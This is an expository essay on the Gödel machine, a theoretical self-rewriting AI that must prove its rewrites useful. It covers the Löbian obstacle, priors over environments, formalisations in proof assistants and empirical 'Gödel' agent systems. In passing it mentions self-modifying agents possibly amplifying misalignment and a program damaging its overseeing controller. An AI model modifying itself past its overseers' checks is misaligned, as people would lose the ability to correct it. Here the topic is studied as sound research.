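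If T is ZFC without the extra axioms, and ZFC is consistent, none of this happens, but step 2 of the derivation fails, even for actions that the agent knows to be bad. Suppose T proves that driving off the cliff is worse than parking. To be sure that a successor using T will not drive off the cliff, the agent wants to prove that T contains no proof of the opposite. But an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that T fails to prove even one statement would show that T is consistent, which T cannot prove if it is consistent. The agent therefore cannot prove by this route that its successor will never find a proof in favour of driving off the cliff.

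Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent with ZFC as its theory is "not able to rewrite itself", but their argument rules out only a general proof, one that covers all the successor's decisions without examining them. The delivery robot has only two possible observations to consider, so if the new suggester is a known program that finishes quickly, T can prove by direct calculation what it will propose in each case and then compare the utilities. This method is hopeless for a successor that will search for proofs over millions of steps and respond to observations nobody has listed.

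### A Gödel machine as its own fallback

Fallenstein and Soares then apply the model to Schmidhuber's design, which they consider somewhat more realistic than their own because it doesn't divide time into large steps. In their terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to become another such agent, and so on. If the machine does nothing, it counts as rewriting itself into an identical machine, which matches Schmidhuber's default branch.

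Fallenstein and Soares describe two difficulties in their working paper. The first arises when a Gödel machine tries to rewrite itself into another that checks proofs in the same theory. The present verifier cannot prove that this theory is consistent, so the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle. It could still approve successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares find this undesirable because each such rewrite would reduce what the machine can prove.

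The other difficulty concerns the default branch, on which the machine goes on accepting proofs in its theory. The machine cannot prove that this theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, so the old software might accept any policy, even an optimal one, if its suggester happened to produce a proof that uses the contradiction. The machine cannot rule this out, so according to Fallenstein and Soares it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback.

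Suppose that no policy could earn more than 1,000 units, that switching is worth 700, and that the old software would in fact earn 300. A proof of (2) must show that the default branch earns less than 700. But if the theory were inconsistent, the searcher might find a contradiction, use it to "prove" that the best possible program is useful, and earn nearly 1,000. The proof has to exclude this outcome, however unlikely it is. Schmidhuber's relaxed condition (3) hardly helps, because it still requires switching to earn at least as much as the default branch, and 700 falls short of nearly 1,000. It would help only if switching were provably optimal.

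The conclusion about "any given action" is too broad. In the lever example, no later program on the default branch can earn more than 910 units, even one that the searcher accepts because of a contradiction. Switching earns 940 units, so the target theorem is provable without assuming consistency. The argument works only where a lucky program on the default branch could earn as much as the proposed one.

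The objection also loses some force when the machine has a deadline and a fully known environment. A could then prove by calculation which proofs the old software will find before the deadline, without relying on a general statement about consistency. However, as with the simulations that Moser and colleagues discuss, the calculation would take longer than the machine's lifetime, so the obstacle for such a machine is the length of the proof.

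Fallenstein and Soares revised the paper before it appeared in the conference proceedings. A second wording of the passage on Gödel machines probably comes from that revision, and it makes a different argument. A machine G1 has a fallback policy that would turn it into G2, which has the same proof searcher. G1 considers instead becoming G2′, a Gödel machine with a very slightly modified searcher. It must prove that G2′ will obtain at least as much utility as G2. The obvious proof relies on the fact that G2′ will also carry out only rewrites that its searcher has shown to be useful. This helps only if G1 can prove that the theorems G2′ proves are true, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

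In the working paper's version of the objection, the machine cannot prove an upper bound on the utility of the default branch, because the old software might wrongly accept something excellent. In the second version, it cannot prove a lower bound on the utility of switching, because the new software might wrongly accept something terrible. The second argument is more convincing because it does not depend on a lucky accident and concerns the kind of rewrite Schmidhuber expects to be common. It also applies when the theorem requires only "at least as much" utility, so moving from (2) to (3) does not avoid it.

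But even an agent that could use (8) might fail to approve G2′, because condition (6) is much harder to meet in a Gödel machine. A new fallback can easily be as good as doing nothing, but here the old fallback is to become G2, and its utility includes the effects of every rewrite that G2 would go on to make. Suppose G2 would earn 300 units with its present software but will find a rewrite that brings its total to 800, while G2′ would find the same rewrite sooner and earn 850. If the agent trusts the proofs of G2′, it can conclude only that the rewrites G2′ makes leave it no worse off than keeping its software. That guarantees perhaps 300 units, which is less than 800. The agent would also have to prove that G2′ finds rewrites at least as good as those G2 would find, for instance because it generates the same proofs in the same order but faster.

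### Reactions from Schmidhuber's group

Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, had acknowledged the difficulty before the 2014 paper. He was consulting MIRI about his attempt to build a Gödel machine, and in a 2013 interview with MIRI he listed "the implications of Löb's Theorem" among the remaining possible theoretical hurdles, referring to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He did not propose a solution.

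Steunebrink also considered whether results about parents and children apply to a machine that changes its own running code. He distinguished "in vivo" modification, in which an agent alters itself, from "ex vivo" modification, in which it alters a copy, and he understood the 2013 paper to be about copies. He thought ex vivo modification generalises in vivo modification. If so, a Gödel machine cannot avoid the obstacle by overwriting its software instead of building a successor. He saw a further difficulty with in vivo modification, because automated reasoning usually assumes that the data stay fixed during the reasoning, and here the data include the reasoner's own changing state.

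Later work still treats the obstacle as serious for agents that need proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. This is close to what Ames had in mind. This does not help a Gödel machine as Schmidhuber defines it, because although the utility function in equation (1) is an expected value, the machine must still prove a theorem about that value before it may switch.

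Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a reply to Yudkowsky's claim or to Fallenstein and Soares. His closest response is his general position that the machine ignores rewrites whose usefulness it cannot prove. On that view, a machine that cannot prove that G2′ is useful keeps its old searcher, and Theorem 4.1 remains true of whatever rewrites it does make. His remark that people could not do much better is less persuasive here. Engineers who believe that A is sound would accept G2′ if they could see that it searches for the same proofs a little faster, but they would be relying on A's soundness, which the machine cannot derive from A.

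## Whether expected utility in an unknown environment can be stated and proved

A target theorem also depends on what A states about the environment. In equation (1), u is an expected value under a distribution μ that Schmidhuber calls "possibly unknown". A only has to state that μ belongs to a set M of possible distributions, which reflects what the designers know about how the environment may react. If M has several members, equation (1) can give a different value of u for each. Target theorem (2) doesn't mention M, so the designers have to decide how to compare the two branches when u varies across the members of M.

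### A proof for every member of M, or a prior over M

Suppose M contains two distributions, which agree on the present state of the environment but differ in how it will respond. This invented table shows what the machine earns in each, with two weighted averages:

| | Switching | Not switching |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 |
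| Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 3 | 3.5 |

The designers could require a proof of (2) for every member of M. In the example, a sound A cannot prove this, because (2) is false in environment 2. The machine therefore keeps its software, although switching could gain 10 units and could lose at most 5.

They could instead add a prior to A, which gives each member of M a weight. The utility is then a weighted average:

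u(s, Env) = sum over μ in M of w(μ) × uμ(s, Env)

Here uμ is the utility under μ, and w(μ) is the weight of μ given the present states. The first pair of weights makes (2) true and the second makes it false. Switching is better whenever environment 1 has a weight above one third, so A need not fix the weights exactly. An axiom that environment 1 has a weight of at least 0.4 would be enough.

With a prior, the machine can also use inconclusive evidence. Suppose environment 1 starts with a weight of 0.3, and the machine records an observation that is three times as likely in environment 1 as in environment 2. The weight of environment 1 rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56, and switching becomes the better choice. If (2) has to hold for every member of M, the same observation changes nothing, because it doesn't rule out environment 2.

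A third option is to judge each branch by its worst result in M. Both branches then score 0, so (2) is false, but the relaxed condition (3) is true and would let the machine switch.

Schmidhuber's paper supports more than one reading. The full statement of his sample theorem about future inputs begins with "for all t1 and all μ in M", as in the first approach. But he explains the probability in that theorem as relative to an "axiomatized prior distribution", which suggests the second. The choice between the two approaches matters most when M is large.

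### When M contains every computable environment

Schmidhuber's first example of M is the set of all distributions that a program could compute from the history so far. This set very probably contains the true environment, but it is so broad that almost no proof of the first kind is possible.

Suppose a lever has yielded 1 unit for each of its first 1,000 presses, and a switchprog would keep pressing it while the present software would stop. M contains an environment in which the lever keeps yielding 1 unit per press, and another that behaves identically for 1,000 presses but then yields units only at steps when the machine doesn't press. The second environment is computable, because its program needs only a counter and one extra rule. Another thousand successful presses would rule it out, but M also contains an environment that reverses after 2,000.

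The same construction works against almost any rewrite. If the two branches ever produce different outputs, some member of M gives reward from then on only for the default branch's output, so (2) is false for that member. The construction fails only for goals whose rewards don't depend on the environment's reactions. In Schmidhuber's network problem, for instance, the length of the path the machine has found determines the reward, and there are no further inputs.

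A prior can make the reversing lever unimportant without excluding it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the unknown μ the main remaining problem and replaces it with a universal mixture of environments. This builds on Ray Solomonoff's prior, in which a program of l bits contributes a weight of 2^−l to the data it outputs. If the rule that reverses the lever adds 20 bits to the program, the reversing lever has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one.

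But such a prior is hard to reason about. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) classifies statements of the form "given the data so far, the probability of this continuation exceeds q" under Solomonoff's prior. No procedure can list exactly the true ones. A procedure can list all the theorems of A, so if A is sound, some of these true statements have no proof in A. A proof may still exist for a particular rewrite, since a finite proof can establish facts about incomputable quantities.

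The prior also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a universal prior under which AIXI with a finite lifetime is indifferent between all actions. If A contained that prior, a rewrite that changed only the machine's actions could never satisfy (2) but would always satisfy (3). Designers therefore can't treat a universal prior as a neutral default.

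### What the Speed Prior adds

Schmidhuber's petrol-seeking robot uses the Speed Prior instead. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) derives this prior from the postulate that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. Schmidhuber reasons that if a machine deterministically computes everything we observe, it presumably has limited resources.

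The postulate lets a proof bound the effect of environments it doesn't cover. For example, suppose that the constant of proportionality is 1, that the bound also holds for environments that react to outputs, and that the rest of the machine's life is worth between 0 and 100 units. A proof covers all environment programs that reproduce the inputs so far and reach the end of the machine's life within a billion steps. Together they have a weight of one in a million, and switching is better in them by 2 units on average. Slower programs have a total weight of at most one in a billion, a thousandth as much. Even if switching lost 100 units in all of them, it would still be better by about 1.9 units on average across all the programs.

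Solomonoff's prior offers no such cut-off, because a short program keeps its full weight however long it runs.

The proof would still have to cover a huge number of programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that Schmidhuber's prior is computable in exponential time but not in polynomial time. A Gödel machine could therefore use the prior only where a proof can treat many environments at once.

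The Speed Prior also assumes a deterministic world, which Schmidhuber describes as a stronger and more radical assumption than Solomonoff's. Filan and colleagues prove that, for deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time, the number of errors made by a predictor using the prior grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. It was still an open question how well the prior predicts sequences that involve chance, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports no results on this either. This matters for the robot because Schmidhuber describes its environment as probabilistic. He claims that the prior permits near-optimal predictions there, but the known guarantee covers only data that come from a prior of this kind.

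### Observations that contradict the axioms

A false environment axiom can lead to false target theorems even if A remains consistent. An observation that contradicts the axiom is more dangerous because it makes A inconsistent, as in the corridor example, and every target theorem is then provable.

Suppose A states that every press of the lever produces the input '1', but at step 700 a contact fails and the input is '0'. Once state2theorem has recorded the '0', a proof technique can derive a contradiction and, from it, the target theorem for whatever code is in switchprog. Every step is valid, so check() accepts the proof. Theorem 4.1 does not rule this out because it assumes that A is consistent. The searcher may also find this proof early. With two possible instructions, as before, a technique of twelve instructions has a prior probability of 1/4,096, while a genuine proof that needs forty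 instructions has a prior probability of about one in a trillion.

The searcher clears the proof before it tests each new technique, so a fault that leaves no trace is dangerous only while the reading stays in storage. But many faults leave traces. For example, if the software counts its rewards and the counter is at 699 when the axioms imply 700, any later technique can derive the contradiction.

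Schmidhuber correctly replies that probabilistic settings avoid "certain issues of axiomatic consistency", but a machine with probabilistic axioms may still not learn from a failed prediction. Suppose A states that each press of a lever yields one unit of reward with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Ten failures in a row have a probability of 10^−20 but are consistent with A, which still implies that the next press will yield a reward with probability 0.99. The machine therefore values 100 more presses of a broken lever at 99 units, and can use this value to prove false target theorems.

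The reply works better if A allows for the fault. If the prior gives a weight of 0.999 to the lever just described and 0.001 to a broken lever that never yields anything, one failure raises the probability that the lever is broken to 9%, and a second raises it to 91%. The next press is then worth about 0.09 units instead of 0.99. This works only if the designers thought of broken levers or chose a prior broad enough to include them.

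If every member of M assigns probability 0 to an observation, the expected value given that observation involves a division by zero. Many proof assistants avoid undefined terms by setting such quotients to 0. If A did the same, both branches could have a utility of 0, and any rewrite would satisfy (3).

Modeling the environment probabilistically also doesn't account for hardware errors. If a bit in storage flips by accident, the observed state contradicts the deterministic hardware axioms. Schmidhuber therefore suggests extending the probabilities to the hardware, and thinks this may be the most realistic approach. He adds that no theorem would then be certain, and that proof verification would have to take this into account. He doesn't specify how probable a target theorem would have to be before check() could accept it. Any threshold below 1 would bring back a risk that adds up over many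 rewrites.

### Expected utility in proof assistants

In October 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never come across a formal system for expected utility and was not sure that anyone had formalised the field the way set theory and geometry had been. He saw two further problems: proving facts about expected utility in abstract models of the world, and proving that a program that rewrites other programs has high expected utility.

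Researchers have since closed much of the first gap with proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs. In Isabelle, for example, a small kernel applies the rules of inference. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can cause an error message but not an invalid proof. A Gödel machine's few proof instructions serve the same purpose as this kernel.

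Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalises the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in Lean, another proof assistant. A lottery assigns a probability p(x) to each outcome x in a finite set, and its expected utility is the sum of p(x) × u(x). The theorem concerns someone's preferences between lotteries and assumes three things about them:

- The preferences rank all lotteries without cycles.
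- If one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixtures of the first and third are better than the second and others are worse.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.

Anyone with such preferences ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. With the weights 0.3 and 0.7, switching is a lottery of this kind that yields 10 units with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7. Li's definition would also cover the life of a Gödel machine with a known last step and finitely many possible inputs, because such a machine has finitely many possible histories. However, the theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't help designers choose a prior.

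Other work adds time and actions by formalising Markov decision processes, in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) covers processes with finitely many states and derives a way to calculate the expected value of any policy. It also proves that an optimal policy exists if each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a constant factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 unit per step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 units. Equation (1) has no such factor, so a Gödel machine could use the method for calculating values but not the proof that an optimal policy exists.

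*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) verifies an algorithm for larger processes, whose states consist of several variables. The algorithm relies on an unverified solver for linear programs, but a verified checker tests a certificate for each of the solver's answers. Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier agent similarly has one component that proposes answers and another that checks them.

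The environment of a Gödel machine may respond to the whole history, and its last step may be unknown. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, now contains the tools to define expected values in this case. A Markov kernel assigns to each possible history a probability distribution over the next event. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines an infinite sequence of kernels into one distribution over complete histories. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) presents the formal proof, and *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) shows how the theorem applies to a procedure that chooses each query based on earlier answers. In a Gödel machine, one kernel could describe the environment's next input and another the machine's next output. Eμ in equation (1) would then be the average over the resulting distribution.

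*TorchLean* (2026) defines decision processes with such kernels and includes a small grid world defined entirely in Lean. It also accepts records from outside simulators, which Lean checks for the right form and can prove results about. The simulator stays outside the proof, just as the real environment stays outside any proof in A.

A proof assistant doesn't guarantee that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) separates translating an informal theorem into a Lean statement that captures the intended meaning from proving that statement. Lean can check the proof automatically. The wrong goals and missing closing axioms in the earlier examples would all be translation errors.

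So Yudkowsky's first complaint no longer holds, and researchers have made progress on his second for models whose probabilities are given. These formalisations don't address his third, because their policies choose actions within a model, and none of them is a program that searches for proofs about its own utility and may then replace itself.

### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

By 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that could run a first Gödel machine written in self-referential code. They also described a family of possible designs that differ in how they search for proofs. Another design followed in 2012. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites it but says a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents appeared.

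In his interview with MIRI, Steunebrink describes the resulting system, Sleight, which translates programs written in Scheme into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine. A running program can inspect and change its variables, source code and call stack (the record of unfinished procedures). On an ordinary desktop computer, it has about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. A program can easily cripple itself, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine. The planned Gödel machine also has a scheduler, which divides time between the solver and the searcher. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

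Sleight's hardware axioms are easier to write because its designers need to describe only one interpreter, whose rules Steunebrink calls extremely simple. Sleight keeps a stack of the interpreter's saved states. To inspect the level above, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there. Some other self-inspecting systems use a tower of interpreters, where each program runs on an interpreter that itself runs on another. Steunebrink objects that if the tower has no top, the rules for what the whole machine does must be circular or lack a foundation.

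The team had not finished encoding these rules. Besides them, Steunebrink mentions an initial utility function but no axioms about rewards or an environment, and he reports no rewrite that the system had proved useful. Even complete rules for Sleight would describe only the virtual machine, so A would be sound only if the physical computer ran that machine correctly.

The more recent preprint *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also leaves the choice of axioms open. Its design takes A and u as read-only inputs, whereas Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite both.

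### Systems that test rewrites instead of proving them useful

Most systems now named after Gödel don't attempt a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote about self-describing programs) argues that proving a change to an AI system is beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. A proof would need axioms about how the underlying language model reacts to the tool, and nobody knows how to write them.

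The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it in the archive if it can still edit code.

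The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements partly carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, replacing the first agent with the best one raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

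These scores are noisy estimates. Most agents that passed a first check on 10 SWE-bench tasks were tested on only 50 more. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, chance alone typically shifts its score on 60 tasks by about 6 points. On Polyglot, the measured success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, a gain of 24 points, but the gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores probably accounts for part of the difference.

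The system also assumes, in place of the utility axioms, that better scores on coding benchmarks indicate a better ability to self-improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment if the benchmarks miss properties such as safety. The agents can't rewrite the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

In *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model changes its own logic, guided by high-level objectives in a prompt. The goal is therefore stated in ordinary language, and u has no formal definition. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This criterion is closer to target theorem (2), because the utility of a rewrite depends on the later rewrites it makes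 possible.

Reported scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The systems use different language models, so the figures don't show how much of the gain comes from better self-modification.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. A system's utility U is its expected score on examples from a stated distribution. The designers choose a limit δ on the probability that the machine ever adopts a change that fails to raise U. With δ = 0.05, the k-th test may have an error probability of at most 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. This allowance is 0.025 for the first test and about 0.0083 for the second, and the allowances for all tests add up to 0.05. Because the probability of at least one error can't exceed this sum, the limit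 holds for any number of tests, provided each test is valid given everything that came before.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let an image classifier train with different learning rates and tested the best candidate on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The candidate was right and the existing version wrong in 3,941 cases, and the reverse was true in 954. If the candidate were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of winning each of these cases, so chance is practically ruled out as an explanation. The system adopted the candidate, which scored 77.35% on separate images, up from 65.36% for the previous version. It then trained new candidates from the adopted version. The next candidate had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but it won only 401 cases and lost 405, so the system rejected it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single run with two tests can't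 show whether the error limit holds over a long series.

They examined longer series in a simpler numerical task with known utilities. In one setting, systems that used only a quick screening test adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The full procedure made no such error but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change did equally well there, so this result doesn't show that the shared error limit was necessary.

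Confirming a small improvement takes many observations. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 2,750 paired observations are enough to detect a gain of 10 points with 90% probability at the second attempt. A gain of 1 point needs about 275,000, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gain. Later attempts need more evidence because their error allowances are smaller.

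This approach needs neither a set M nor a prior, but it does need a distribution from which the system can repeatedly draw fresh examples. A Gödel machine has only one life, so it can't draw such repeated samples. Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator outside the part the system may rewrite, and they don't claim to compare the whole future after a change with the future without it. A change that raises the present score but makes later improvements harder to find could pass their test, whereas target theorem (2) would include that loss.

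## Which rewrites can be proved without self-trust

A proof of target theorem (2) often has to account for programs that a proof searcher will accept later. One approach is to assume that these programs will be good because A has proved them useful, but Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust. The other is to assume nothing about them and show that switching yields more utility whatever they do. The second approach justifies more rewrites than Fallenstein and Soares suggest, but it usually fails for the faster proof searchers that Schmidhuber expects the machine to adopt.

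### The replies of 2004

Yudkowsky's message of 21 October 2004 quotes two replies to his claim that the machine must prove "if the proof-verifier accepts P, then P". Goertzel thought the machine only has to prove that if the new verifier accepts P, then either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted P too. Dai pointed out that the purpose of a new prover is speed, not new theorems, so the machine only has to prove that the new prover will prove a theorem if and only if the present one will.

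Löb's theorem does not prevent either proof. If the new verifier is a faster program that accepts exactly the proofs valid in A, the machine can prove this by comparing the code of the two verifiers, much as one might prove that two sorting programs always produce the same list. Both conditions then hold, and would even if A were inconsistent, because they show only that the new verifier is as trustworthy as the old one.

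Because (2) is a comparison, a relative guarantee might be enough to prove it. Yudkowsky objected that doing the same thing faster can make matters worse, as in the electric-shock example. Dai answered that designers can choose the axioms so that the only way to prove that a new verifier raises expected utility is to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs, but faster.

Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do that. He could imagine proving exact theorems, such as that alpha-beta search, a shortcut for game-playing programs, has the same outcome as the full search it replaces. But proving that a shortcut is probably useful even though it sometimes fails seemed to him a new class of problem. Dai's condition avoids that problem by requiring exact agreement, but it leaves Yudkowsky's question about the axioms open.

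An axiom stating that a faster verifier is better is redundant if the other axioms already imply it, and can make the axiom system A inconsistent if they don't. Suppose a machine has an endless life with discounted rewards, and its searcher only ever considers one switchprog, which would end all reward. A can then prove that if A is inconsistent, the searcher will eventually accept this program, and a faster verifier will make that happen sooner, which lowers utility. Since a faster verifier always raises utility under the extra axiom, A can prove that it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, A is therefore inconsistent.

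The designers could instead put a bonus for faster verifiers into u, which would make the axiom true by definition. But if the bonus were 50 units, the machine would give up 40 units of ordinary reward to get it.

Yudkowsky proposed isolating the verifier. To replace it, the machine would have to prove, without considering utility, that the old verifier would accept any proof the new one accepts. To rewrite anything else, it would have to prove that the rewrite yields higher expected utility, assuming that the verifier admits only correct theorems. He was not sure that this assumption was permissible.

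Yudkowsky also listed the proposal's drawbacks. The machine would no longer apply the same criterion to all its parts, and some parts, such as the interface between the verifier and the rest, would have to stay fixed, which weakens Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can modify itself completely. The test for new verifiers would also need a new self-referential construction, because the old theory has to contain a copy of itself together with the test. Yudkowsky had not formalised any of the proposal and warned that it might contain a catastrophic flaw.

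In another message from the same exchange, Yudkowsky added that it was unclear how the machine would judge an admissible verifier to be superior. His test admits a verifier that rejects every proof, though Dai's "if and only if" excludes it. The designers could define "superior" as taking fewer steps per proof, but the machine would then judge verifiers by speed instead of u, and Theorem 4.1 would not cover changes to the verifier.

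### Whether trust needs a proof at all

Years later, commenters in the forum thread *AI reflection problem* disagreed about whether Dai had solved the problem. In one commenter's formula for Dai's condition, the present system proves, for every P, that it proves P if and only if the new system does. If the two systems are the same, this is a tautology.

Another commenter replied, correctly, that the machine would then have to act on what is good if it is consistent, which would let it copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that permits the copying. Suppose the machine may switch whenever A proves "if A is consistent, the rewrite is useful". A proves this conditional exactly when the stronger theory A + Con(A) proves that the rewrite is useful. A successor with the same rule therefore acts on the theorems of A + Con(A), and assuming that A is consistent does not let the machine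 prove that this stronger theory is consistent too.

A third commenter asked why consistency should enter the calculation at all, since a good rewrite is one with valuable consequences and inconsistency is only one of the things that would usually make them worse. The answer in the thread was that a Gödel machine's expected values allow for uncertainty about its surroundings, but not for uncertainty about whether a piece of mathematics is true. Without either a proof that the successor's theory is consistent or a probability that it is, the machine cannot calculate the successor's expected utility.

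The machine doesn't need the exact utility, so that answer is too strong. In the lever example, it could prove (2) without determining whether A is consistent. Consistency matters only if programs that a searcher might accept later could reverse the comparison.

The machine can go on trusting A without a proof that A is sound for as long as it leaves itself unchanged, because check() acts on proofs without requiring one. Before it may hand control to a successor that also trusts A, it needs a proof of (2), which must show that the successor will earn more than the default branch. The machine's existing trust in A does not supply this step, because the way check() behaves is not a premise about utility.

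Another suggestion in the thread gives up full self-modification. A fixed controller replaces the current acting program when it finds a proof that another program has higher expected utility. The commenter expected the controller to find many easy improvements without running into Löb's theorem. This works if the controller compares the two programs as though it would never intervene again. But that comparison is greedy, so the controller could install a program that uses up something a better program would have needed later. If the comparison includes the controller's later interventions, it again depends on how good the programs it accepts will be. The commenter also noted that the acting program could damage the controller's hardware, and another commenter suggested that the controller would then have to reason about itself.

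### What each kind of rewrite needs

There are two ways to prove (2) without assuming anything about later programs. The proof can use bounds, treating later programs as the worst possible if the machine switches and the best possible on the default branch. Or it can show that the same later programs would start at the same times on both branches, so their effects cancel out.

| Rewrite | What the proof must show | Provable without self-trust? |
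|---|---|---|
| Ending proof search altogether | The new program earns more than the default branch possibly could. | Yes, if delay costs more than any later program could recover |
| Changing only outward behaviour | Later rewrites are the same on both branches, and the new behaviour earns more before they start. | Yes, if the behaviour affects neither the search nor what later programs earn |
| A faster verifier that accepts the same proofs | The verifiers agree, and the extra speed raises utility. | Agreement: yes. Higher utility: usually only if later rewrites keep their old timing |
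| A searcher that accepts different proofs | The rewrites it accepts are at least as good as those the old searcher would accept. | Generally no |
| Stronger axioms | Acting on the additional theorems is beneficial. | Generally no |

### Ending the search and the cost of delay

A program that never acts on another proof is the easiest to evaluate, because the machine can follow its code to the end. Later proofs matter only on the default branch, where the old searcher keeps running. Let L be the utility that switching guarantees. Let E be the most that the present software could earn before any later program could start, and C the most that any program at all could earn from then on. Target theorem (2) follows if

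L > E + C  (9)

In the lever example, L is 940, E is 0 and C is 910. Because C allows for any later program, the proof holds even against the optimal policy in Fallenstein and Soares's objection. Such cases are also possible in their own model. If an action has an expected utility of 0.94, and no later policy could bring the total above 0.91 after the fallback action, then ZFC can prove strict improvement without assuming its own consistency.

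For (9) to hold, u must be defined so that delay loses utility that no later program can recover. If u is a sum of rewards, the reward per step must have an upper limit, and waiting must not lengthen the machine's life. The proposed program must also come close to that limit. A switchprog that pressed the lever at 95% of the steps from 61 to 1,000 would earn 893 units, less than the 910 that a program could earn by starting later and never missing a press. To satisfy (9), the switchprog must miss fewer than 30 presses. The same number applies if the machine lives for a million steps, so the switchprog must then miss less than about 0.003% of them.

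A forum commenter in *AI reflection problem* reached a similar conclusion without the calculation, writing that the first improvement the machine finds will probably look like an immediate jump to optimality. The commenter saw no reason why the proof search should ever succeed if the best strategy is uncomputable or if A cannot prove that it is the best.

The argument can still work for an endless life if u discounts later rewards. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99. Pressing forever, starting ten steps from now, is worth about 90 units, while a program that starts 40 steps from now can earn at most about 67.

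The argument fails if u doesn't depend on when something happens. Suppose u is 1 if the machine ever presses a certain button and 0 otherwise. A switchprog that presses it at once has a utility of 1, but the old software might also find a program that presses it later. To prove (2), the machine would have to show that this won't happen. But it can prove the relaxed condition (3), because utility can't exceed 1. In Schmidhuber's network problem, too, a later program may catch up completely, because only the best path found by the end counts.

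### Changing only outward behaviour

Lower bounds on reward favour programs that delete the proof searcher. Suppose a variant of the lever switchprog replaces only the problem solver and leaves the searcher running beside it. The new solver presses the lever from step 61 on. As on the default branch, the searcher clears its storage until step 80 and then resumes testing. A proof that assumes nothing about what the searcher will accept can guarantee only the 20 units of reward from steps 61 to 80, because a harmful program might start loading at step 81. This is far below 910, even though keeping the searcher seems more cautious.

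Matching the branches solves this problem. Suppose the searcher would accept the same programs at the same steps on both branches, and that earlier presses don't affect how much later ones earn. Any later program then earns the same amount on both branches. By the time a later program can start loading, the machine that switched is ahead by at least 20 units, so (2) holds. The proof works even if A is inconsistent, because a harmful program would do the same damage on both branches.

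The condition on the searcher is strict. In Schmidhuber's design, proof techniques can read any part of the storage, including the solver's code and the latest inputs. If a technique reads the lever input, a press can change the proof it produces. The machine must therefore show that the search uses nothing the new solver changes. The match can also fail because of the environment, for instance if each press wears out the lever.

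Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes the solver carry out experiments and use the results to increase its reward. If the solver uses the results, its code determines what it will do with each possible outcome, so a proof can evaluate that behavior. But if the experiments are meant to help the searcher find better rewrites, their value depends on how good those rewrites will be, so the proof requires self-trust.

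He also lists changing how the machine divides its time between solver and searcher among the simplest possible rewrites. The code may be simple, but the proof usually isn't, because more time for the searcher brings later rewrites forward and more time for the solver delays them. Since the timing of those rewrites then differs between the branches, the proof would have to establish whether they are worth having sooner.

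### Doubling the speed of a searcher subroutine

Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a proof that doubling the speed of a searcher subroutine is worthwhile. Whether that proof is easy depends on how the machine uses the time saved.

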